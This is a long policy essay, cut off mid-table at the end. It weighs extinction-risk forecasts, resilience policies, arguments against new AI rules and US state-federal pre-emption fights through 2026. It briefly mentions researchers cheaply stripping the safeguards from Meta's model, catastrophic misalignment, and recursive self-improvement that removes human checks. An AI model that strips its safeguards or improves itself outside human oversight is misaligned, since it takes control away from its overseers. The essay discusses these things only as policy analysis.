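The forecasters' written reasons don't help her choose. Some imagined an AI that persuaded the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Others imagined one that cooled the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally killed everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think the forecasters had special knowledge that made their hunches better than other people's. If they had to choose, they would trust the superforecasters, since specialists have tended to forecast worse than people trained in forecasting.

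Four years after the tournament, politicians still use numbers like these. In November 2026, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Senator Bernie Sanders called for action and cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, gave 15 per cent and called herself an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor would call that optimistic only if the figure were about a thousand times lower. If people can interpret the same number so differently, it isn't clear what a legislator learns from hearing it.

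### The forecaster who never goes below 1 per cent

Even an excellent record may not show that a forecaster's estimates of extinction risk are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment about two forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1 per cent, so she says 1 per cent even when the true chance is one in a million. Her forecasts of extinction could therefore be ten thousand times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how long it would take to notice this from the two forecasters' records.

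The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. For events with a true chance of 0.1 per cent, the perfect forecaster averages 0.000999 and the other forecaster 0.00108. This gap is tiny, and it arises only on very improbable events, which are one question in a hundred if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Luck affects scores much more on the other questions. When both forecasters say 80 per cent, each scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

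A judge would need about a trillion forecasts from each forecaster to be 95 per cent sure that the perfect one would score better. A hundred million would be enough under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is impossible to detect in practice.

This goes too far, because it depends on the two forecasters answering different sets of questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. A judge could also look at the rare events separately. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and none happens. If 1 per cent had been right every time, there would have been only about a 5 per cent chance of that, so the judge would have good reason to suspect her of exaggerating.

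Their conclusion about extinction still holds, though, because a forecaster could be excellent at predicting bank failures and freak storms and still know nothing about superintelligent AI. Nobody can test her skill at predicting human extinction by asking her 300 questions about it and waiting for the results.

The tournament's organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to score the answers, so they rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. This method had worked as well as ordinary scoring in tests such as forecasting the effects of Covid policies. But it relies on people getting closer to the truth when they try harder, and there may be too little evidence about AI for that to happen. Now that the medians are public, participants in a future tournament could also score well by staying close to them, and the groups might then appear to agree even though nobody had learned anything.

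Narayanan and Kapoor also make a weaker complaint, about the logarithmic score. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will lean towards the top of her range. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 5 per cent or practically nothing. Her expected score is best if she reports the average, 2.5 per cent. That figure isn't inflated, because a cost-benefit analysis would need the same average.

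### What the critics of this argument get right

The step-by-step method in Tokson's reply helps locate the disagreement, though it doesn't produce a reliable number. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They disagree with Tokson about the next step, where a capable system acquires enough power to do catastrophic damage. They think people can prevent this by limiting what each system can access and keeping the authority to stop it. The most useful evidence for legislators would therefore be about how much access companies give their systems and whether the limits hold.

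Professional forecasters add that everyone who takes a position on AI is forecasting. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" is also making an estimate, but a number would be less vague and would let others see how far they disagree. Numerical forecasts can also be useful when a situation has no close precedent. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 per cent. They had raised it to 70 per cent by 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

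Narayanan and Kapoor would accept that example, because the question had a deadline and a clear answer. They want governments to use such forecasts, for instance about AI's effects on jobs or military spending. But what a forecast shows depends on how the question is worded. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with that forecast, because the question defined parity as doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They don't think exam results show whether AI will replace workers, let alone whether it will kill people.

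A reader of their extinction essay raised a problem that would remain even if the forecasts were accurate. A forecast of extinction already includes a guess about what governments will do. Suppose a forecaster says 1 per cent because she expects strict regulation. A legislator who cited her figure as a reason not to regulate would undermine the assumption behind it. The legislator needs an estimate of how much a particular law would change the risk, and the tournament medians that people quote come from questions that didn't ask for one.

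Doubt about risk estimates also applies to reassuring ones. Another reader pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast made without a set of past cases. They answer part of this objection with a rule about the burden of proof, under which only people who want to restrict freedom have to justify their estimates. A liberal might well accept that as a political principle, but it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

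Some people who dismiss the danger have no better method for predicting it than those who fear it. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, the technologist Jerry Kaplan called extinction through AI "a made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction and compared it to an alien landing, though he admitted that he couldn't rule out extinction. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain is more careful in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). He thinks anyone with a firm timetable for self-improving AI is "deluded or selling something", but he notes that some of the most aggressive predictions of 10 or 15 years ago have come true.

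Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that threats to humanity were valid things to worry about and that he was glad people were researching them. But he objects to laws that restrict people based on a guess. This is a reasonable objection to a ban on AI development. It is a much weaker objection to a law that makes a company report its accidents, because such a law imposes little burden and would be useful even if the risk turned out to be zero.

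### Rules that don't need a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that people with very different values can accept, a requirement they call value pluralism. They also want policies to stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. A law against using a cloned voice to defraud pensioners meets both requirements. Nobody can reasonably deny that pensioners lose money to fraud, and the law would still be worth having if AI stopped improving.

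"AI as Normal Technology" argues that legislators can't always compromise between people who expect superintelligent AI and people who don't. If superintelligent AI is coming, it may be safest to let only a few closely watched organisations have powerful models. If AI is normal technology, that restriction would concentrate power and leave everyone else less able to defend themselves. A compromise on who may have the models could fail in either case.

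They propose resilience as the main strategy against catastrophe and sort the measures into four groups, the first three of which they describe as "no regret" policies.

| Group | Examples | If AI became superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | Support for the free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks, transparency duties for developers, technical experts in government | Still useful |
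| Defences and warnings | Early-warning systems, reports of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers | Still useful |
| Spreading AI and its oversight widely | Open release of models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Might make it harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the last group only cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course. This is poor advice for open models, because a government can't recall weights that developers have already published. Open models are the item in the table for which legislators most need to know how likely an extreme risk is, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can know this.

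They intend several of their measures to produce evidence. They distinguish a risk such as nuclear war, where more study won't reveal whether it is going to happen, from one such as the asteroid YR4, where it can. They call risks of the second sort "speculative", and include catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI pursues the wrong goal with disastrous results. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and the astronomers kept measuring until they had settled the question. Calling a risk speculative in this sense is therefore no reason to relax about it.

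For AI, the equivalent would be to find out how criminals actually use it and how often systems fail. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that hardly anyone knows this. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such failures, draws on news reports, so it includes only those that journalists chose to cover. Mandatory reporting of harmful events would provide a more complete record.

Their comparison of cars with social media shows why this matters for bot networks. When a self-driving car hits someone, people can usually tell which company's product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Cruise, an aggressive developer of self-driving cars, lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo. With social media, researchers still can't agree on how much harm the recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Bot networks look much more like social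 media than like cars, so without a deliberate effort to collect evidence, a legislator could wait for years and be no better informed.

### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most defences against misuse belong outside the AI model, and phishing is their clearest example. A criminal and a marketing firm might both ask a model to write a persuasive email to an employee of a large company, and the request doesn't show which of them sent it. If the developer trains the model to refuse, the marketing firm loses a useful tool, while the criminal can split his plan into harmless-looking requests. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also want sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders to catch would-be bioterrorists, whether or not AI had helped them.

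They therefore reject nonproliferation, policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or a ban on publishing weights. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training becomes cheaper every year, so governments would need ever more intrusive controls. If everyone relied on a few approved models, they would also be exposed to the same weaknesses. Computer worms spread rapidly in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows and had the same flaws.

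The experiment in which researchers cheaply stripped the safeguards from Meta's model fits this argument, although Arbel and colleagues use it to support regulating development. Narayanan and Kapoor would conclude that society needs defences outside the model, while Arbel and colleagues would conclude that somebody should have checked the model before Meta released it. Who is right depends on whether the outside defences are good enough, and for biological weapons a single failure could be intolerable.

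Narayanan and Kapoor remove one obstacle to a deepfake law, since nobody has to believe in catastrophe to vote for it. But this is not an argument for deepfake laws in particular, and supporters still have to show that such a law would do some good. *At a glance*, a list of the pair's main essays, includes one from December 2024 on 78 election deepfakes, whose title includes the claim that political misinformation "is not an AI Problem".

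### What they conceded in 2026

By 2026 their main opponents included people who agreed with them that AI's effects on jobs would come slowly. One was the journalist Derek Thompson, who did not think AI's dangers were normal. Thompson (2026) argued that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. He wanted extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies could sell.

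Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

- It restricts people because of harms that officials expect but have not yet seen.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

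A law against publishing sexual deepfakes has none of these features. SB 1047 had the first and arguably the second, since it would have bound developers whose models other people might misuse. It lacked the third because it went through a legislature in the ordinary way. An emergency presidential order requiring every developer to apply for a licence would have all three. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule such measures out, but the more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification they want.

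They are also open to some measures they might once have been expected to oppose. They call American controls on chip exports "a modest intervention", and think that voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare if done well. They admit that attackers may have the advantage for a while, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, they concede, but they doubt it would help for long because openly published models were only a few months behind the best closed ones.

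Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of American government weakens their case for resilience. Resilience requires legislators to find money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of hospitals and small firms to improve their security. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the federal government is bad at this kind of work, and that by May 2026 it had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps supported. Nonproliferation is attractive in such a country because it needs one order to a few companies. They reply that the government should get better at ordinary policymaking, and that a cheaper way of training models could defeat nonproliferation overnight. Both points may be true, but a legislator still has to compare the resilience her government will actually deliver with the restrictions it will actually enforce.

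The bigger change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs a better one. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected the automation of AI research to increase gradually. In the July conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the idea of AI as normal technology "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In September, he went further in an online note, arguing that human involvement usefully slows AI research because it gives people chances to check what is happening. A process with no people in it could remove those checks, and he called such a process a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses.

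This is a shift from the 2025 essay, which approved of regulators who concentrated more on the uses of AI than on its development, with exceptions such as transparency. A rule against leaving AI to develop its successors unsupervised would govern development, and would apply before anyone had been hurt. Narayanan reached this position without giving any probability of extinction. He needs only the premise that people should stay in control of important machinery, which few would dispute. He has not withdrawn the older argument, and the essay on extinction forecasts was still on the list of foundational essays in September.

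People disagree about whether the "unless and until" condition is close to being met. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics objected that Anthropic had blacked out much of the data, and that its spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' abilities. Narayanan's warning also applies, since handing even most tasks to AI falls short of handing over the whole process. The essay warns that alarm about self-improvement will produce bad laws, but it too would support a law to keep people in control of AI development.

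Fist, Khan and colleagues, who take the risk more seriously, use a similar test in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They look for measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if fully automated AI research never becomes dangerous. Their list, like Narayanan and Kapoor's, includes transparency and resilience.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Gebru and Bender object that forecasts of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms, and this objection would stand even if the forecasts were sound. The Brookings podcast *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) took up the same concern in September, asking whether fears for humanity's survival were overshadowing immediate threats.

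The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about harms it was already causing or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

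Reading headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe, but it didn't distract them from present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them as much as before. Across the experiments, people worried much more about present harms than about extinction.

The sample is large and the result is clear, so anyone who claims that frightening headlines make the public forget about bias and misinformation now needs better evidence. But a survey participant can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on extinction has less time for deepfakes. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, so they couldn't show how years of coverage affect the choices of editors, officials and research funders.

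The philosopher Dan Williams told Mounk, in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, that people need to think about all of AI's effects all the time. That is good advice for a philosopher, but legislators have to decide what to take up first. In November 2026, according to Common Dreams, the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari said that the "top priority in Congress" must be to rein in the leading AI laboratories, and called for a ban on superintelligence. Her statement puts extreme risk first, but it doesn't show that Congress gave a deepfake bill lower priority as a result.

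There is some evidence that legislatures can deal with both present harms and catastrophic risks. In 2024, the year of the fight over SB 1047, American state legislators introduced about 700 AI bills and passed dozens, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Nobody knows how many more they would have passed without the argument about catastrophe. Researchers could get a better idea by comparing committee hours, bills and research grants before and after the open letters of 2023.

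Narayanan and Kapoor think the imbalance lies in research grants. In their view, AI safety research concentrates on what models could do and neglects what people do with them. They want more funding for research on risks, including projects that pair researchers from opposing camps. This would address their complaint without reducing the study of extinction.

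## The case for holding back new rules

Some opponents of AI legislation doubt that a country needs even a deepfake law. Using a cloned voice of a finance director to obtain a payment is already fraud. A councillor shown taking a bribe in a faked video can already sue the publisher for defamation, and a patient injured by a faulty AI device can sue its maker under product liability law. On this view, governments should enforce the laws they have. Opponents might add that early rules tend to target the wrong danger, that large firms can afford to comply more easily than small ones, and that people are also harmed when rules delay a useful product or keep it off the market.

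### Permissionless innovation

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised the term "permissionless innovation" for this position in his 2014 book of that name. He argues that people should be free to try out new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them must make a compelling case that serious harm would follow. In his view, governments can deal with most problems as they appear. He puts the burden of proof on the regulator, unlike the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, which puts it on the innovator.

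American federal policy has leaned his way since 2025. In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework. Under it, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). But they could not regulate AI development, punish developers for crimes that other people commit with their products, or unduly burden people for using AI for things that are legal without it. The framework also favours existing agencies over a new AI regulator, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

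The same article describes the administration wavering. In early May 2026, previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about how fast attackers could exploit software flaws. The administration was reportedly considering a rule that developers must get government clearance before they release certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea, which is far from permissionless innovation, to the review of new medicines.

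### No new rules, or rules for particular uses

Howell argues for limiting new rules to specific uses, a much weaker claim than opposing all new rules. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by AEI like her report, gives a technical reason for this approach. Regulators designed their risk-management rules for older "big data" models, and these rules suit general-purpose language models badly. The paper therefore recommends rules for particular applications. Someone who accepts this reasoning could still support a ban on sexual deepfakes.

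An opponent who also rejects such a ban has to show that existing law already covers the harm, and sometimes it doesn't. Suppose a man posts a sexual deepfake of a colleague and labels it as fake. He hasn't tricked anyone out of money, so it isn't fraud. The colleague would struggle to sue for defamation because viewers know the video is false, and whether she could use harassment or privacy law would depend on where she lives. A bot network that complains about a hospital might slightly mislead thousands of readers, none of whom loses enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

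Even a rule about one use can bind the company that makes the tool. Since August 2026, a Minnesota law has barred anyone who controls a website, app or piece of software from letting users "nudify" pictures with AI. The penalty can reach $500,000, and a company can be liable without knowing what its users did. Elon Musk's xAI sued on free-speech grounds and said its policies already ban the conduct. The Justice Department filed a statement warning that heavy state rules could slow the industry, though Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports that it took no side on whether the court should suspend the law. Minnesota's law targets one use, as Howell recommends, but it also punishes a toolmaker for what a third party does, which the White House framework opposes.

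### Aiming at the wrong danger

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, which made little sense for a chatbot that can write poems or screen job applicants. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

Colorado's 2024 law fared worse. It required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and healthcare, and it required companies using the systems to carry out yearly impact assessments. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reports that xAI sued in April 2026, before the law took effect, and that the Justice Department joined the case. In May, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a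 replacement that relies mainly on notices.

Opponents can fairly cite Colorado as a state that legislated early and had to start again. Any company that prepared for the first version probably wasted some money. But Colorado also followed Collingridge's advice by correcting the rule while it was still easy to change. The original law never applied to anyone, so nobody can say whether it targeted the wrong danger.

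### Small firms and captured regulators

In its complaint against the Colorado law, the Justice Department said that the duties would "disproportionately burden small businesses and start-ups", as Prentzel (2026) reports in *Justice Department joins Elon Musk’s xAI in effort to block Colorado AI*. For example, if compliance costs every company $1 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $500 million spends 0.2 per cent of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $5 million spends 20 per cent.

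Legislators can answer the complaint about small firms by exempting them. A June 2026 House draft put its main duties only on companies that had trained the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The complaint therefore has force against laws like Colorado's, which covered companies that merely used AI to make decisions about people, but very little against a law on frontier developers.

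Exemptions do less to prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested licences for the most capable models to a Senate committee in 2023, some critics suspected this motive. Capture can also be unintended. Few people outside the leading companies know how to test a frontier model, so a regulator may end up borrowing the companies' methods and hiring their staff. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Utah's legislators have been considering a version of this problem, in which auditors have a reason to be lenient if the companies they audit choose and pay them.

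However, companies with enough influence to shape a licence can also use that influence to remove a law they dislike. By May 2026, large technology firms were increasingly lobbying Congress for federal standards that would override state laws, policy analysts said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Capture is therefore a reason to ask who drafted a proposal, but it doesn't favour proposals for fewer rules.

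### What delay costs

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) argues that a general pause would give up known benefits to avoid uncertain harms. He points to studies in which AI raised productivity, especially among less skilled or less experienced workers. Many of the feared harms, by contrast, may never occur, and regulating AI alone might not prevent them.

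Estimates of what state regulation costs are much less convincing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the adoption figures are the group's own assumptions. If businesses would adopt AI just as quickly under state laws, more than nine-tenths of the saving disappears.

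### What happened to medical implants

Better evidence comes from fields where economists could compare outcomes with and without a legal burden. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after legal risk rose. The figure is 36 per cent in the working version, Galasso and Luo (2019), *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*

In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its product. Patients couldn't get compensation from Vitek, so many sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied it with a polymer. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants went similarly. Suppliers of plastics and silicone then began to leave the implant market, which brought them little revenue and a lot of legal risk.

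Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose known defects could have explained the result. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but implant patenting then fell by 36 per cent relative to the rest. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from fewer failed implants.

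The study is good evidence that legal risk can suppress innovation, and the mechanism could apply to AI. A developer that sells one model to banks, schools and hospitals might refuse to serve hospitals if a single misdiagnosis could cost it more than all its hospital customers pay. But the study measured the effect of lawsuits after harm, not the effect of a new safety test or licence. Opponents who want to rely on product liability instead of new AI rules are recommending what caused the fall in innovation, and it took a new statute to reverse it.

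A fall of 36 per cent isn't typical either. Galasso and Luo note that the two earlier large studies found that, on average, more liability went along with more research spending or more patents. Their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a lawsuit was active, about seven years on average, the defendant was about 40 per cent less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the category at issue. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuit ended, and other categories were unaffected. The firms' patenting didn't slow down, and the devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than the earlier ones.

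Research on rules that apply before release is more relevant, but it is also divided. Galasso and Luo cite Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1973 that requiring proof that a product worked, in addition to proof that it was safe, had a deterrent effect. They also cite a study of coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, which found that strict quality requirements helped adoption by reducing doubts about the product.

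### What happened to apps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, resembles AI regulation more closely because it imposed duties on software developers in advance. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 for their paper *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the law, which took effect in May 2018. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using an economic model, they estimated that in the long run the law cut consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third.

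In a 2022 response, University of Oxford researchers object that the study had no control condition, meaning apps that the law didn't affect, so it couldn't show how many apps would have disappeared anyway. If Google had removed abandoned apps in the same months for its own reasons, for instance, the study would have counted those exits as an effect of the GDPR. The Oxford researchers think the estimated effect on exits is probably too high. The estimated loss in consumer surplus also leaves out the value of better privacy, which was the law's purpose. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* reports that apps did become less intrusive.

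Even if the true effects were half as large, they should worry anyone drafting an AI law that covers every small developer. But they are weak evidence about a law that applies only to a handful of companies, which already have lawyers and are unlikely to leave the market over a reporting duty.

### False alarms

In a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested the argument, often made by opponents of precaution, that regulators have a history of panicking over nothing. They examined the evidence on 88 cases in which someone had claimed that regulators acted against a danger that did not exist. Only four were false alarms, including the artificial sweetener saccharin and the American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. In many of the other cases, the danger was real or scientists had not settled the question.

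The review seriously weakens the claim that false alarms are common, but it can't show how often warnings are false, because it covers only the alarms people complained about. It also assesses whether a danger was real, but a government can still spend too much on a real danger. Chemicals and diseases leave traces in bodies and rivers that scientists can measure, while nobody can yet measure the risk of losing control of AI in a comparable way.

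AI has had at least one possible false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI could end the delay without a change in the law.

### When there is nobody to sue

The argument for relying on existing law is weakest where lawsuits can't work. In 1984 the legal economist Steven Shavell argued that liability has the advantage over regulation when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, and that it costs less to run because courts act only after harm. He favored regulation where the company couldn't pay for the harm or victims are unlikely to sue.

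The first two points favour Thierer's side, since AI developers know their systems far better than any agency does. The other two favour regulation, and for extreme risks the inability to pay is decisive. In an example with invented figures, a developer worth $10 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that would cost society $1,000 billion. A safety measure that halves the chance would be worth $500 million a year to society. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so the measure saves it only $5 million a year in expected damages. If the measure costs $100 million, the developer won't buy it, however good the courts are. If the accident also kills the people who would have sued, even $5 million is an overestimate.

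Howell proposes insurance for harms that nobody can foresee. Insurance is a sensible answer to deepfake fraud, because insurers will soon have enough claims to set premiums. For a catastrophe, they would have no more data than the forecasters in the 2022 tournament. They would probably exclude catastrophes from the policy or cap the payout, leaving the developer without adequate cover.

Liability also depends on victims finding out what harmed them. The US Food and Drug Administration normally publishes reports of injuries from medical devices, but from 1999 to 2019 it kept reports on about 100 product categories in a database closed to the public. Galasso and Luo found that the availability of this information substantially affected the likelihood of lawsuits. People who want to rely on existing law therefore have a good reason to support one new rule, a duty to report serious AI incidents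 publicly.

### Who gets to decide

In the United States, opponents of new AI rules now largely campaign for pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. States have done most of the legislating, and the CCIA counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) notes that Republican-led Texas is among these states and has banned the development of AI that encourages suicide or crime. Companies complain of a patchwork of state laws. Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, gives the example of laws that require a website to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it could use to do so.

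A federal bill can pre-empt state AI rules and still regulate developers. The June 2026 House draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have frozen state rules on AI development for three years. It would also have required independent audits of the largest developers every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

Supporters of pre-emption have mostly lost so far:

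- **July 2025:** the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **December 2025:** President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- **July 2026:** the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Later that month Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on frontier developers in three areas: risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.
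- **November 2026:** Democrats won both houses of Congress. Trahan then proposed "floor pre-emption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive.

As of early December, no federal statute overrides the states' AI laws. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the president has no authority to override them alone. Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A federal floor would also leave companies with much of the patchwork of state laws they want to escape.

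Political pressure has sometimes worked where legislation failed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, wrote a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the state's Senate leader in February 2026 to oppose the bill, which then died in the Senate. Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in a primary. He objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He is right, and opponents of regulation could say the same about any AI statute that goes unrevised for three years. The U.S. House draft addressed both concerns, because its audits and its freeze would have expired together unless Congress renewed them.

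### Evidence that would settle it

Differences between state laws annoy companies, but they help researchers measure a law's effects. Minnesota has banned nudification tools. If similar states have not, researchers could compare them with Minnesota before and after the ban, counting reports of sexual deepfakes and the ordinary image-editing tools that stop serving Minnesota. If those tools left and the number of victims didn't fall, opponents would have shown that this rule did more harm than good. For laws on developers, researchers could check whether companies deliberately keep their models just below the size at which the duties begin, and whether start-ups move elsewhere.

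Such comparisons would have flaws. A company might apply the strictest state's rule everywhere, which would hide the rule's costs and benefits. But a uniform national rule or a national freeze would remove the comparison group, leaving researchers with the problem the Oxford critics found in the GDPR study.

Comparing states could show what a law cost, though not how many catastrophes it prevented. For extreme risks, knowing the cost may be enough to change a vote. The hypothetical rule was worth its cost only if the chance of catastrophe was at least 1 per cent, a threshold that the AI experts' median forecast met and the superforecasters' did not. If the rule turned out to cost a tenth as much, the threshold would fall to 0.1 per cent and both forecasts would meet it. If it cost ten times as much, the threshold would rise to 10 per cent and neither would.

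## How much time there is, and what waiting would teach

A government can wait to see what other places' laws cost before passing its own. Whether it should depends on how soon AI might become dangerous and what the government would learn in the meantime. Forecasters disagree widely about dates, and most of their dates are for the arrival of very capable AI rather than for a catastrophe. Their forecasts therefore don't establish that a catastrophe is decades away, which people who think there is plenty of time often say.

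### Dates for advanced AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Under the survey's strict definition, an AGI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the person.

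The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so an expert who gave all the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 80 per cent of 50 per cent, or 40 per cent. The same arithmetic gives 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065.

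Other forecasters gave dates for different things. Sentinel, a team that forecasts global risks, asked about superintelligence. Metaculus has two questions about general AI, and its forecasts below are as of July 2026. OpenAI set itself a target in *Research acceleration* (2026), and Anthropic extended a trend in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

| Source | What it dates | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
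| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, as defined above | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
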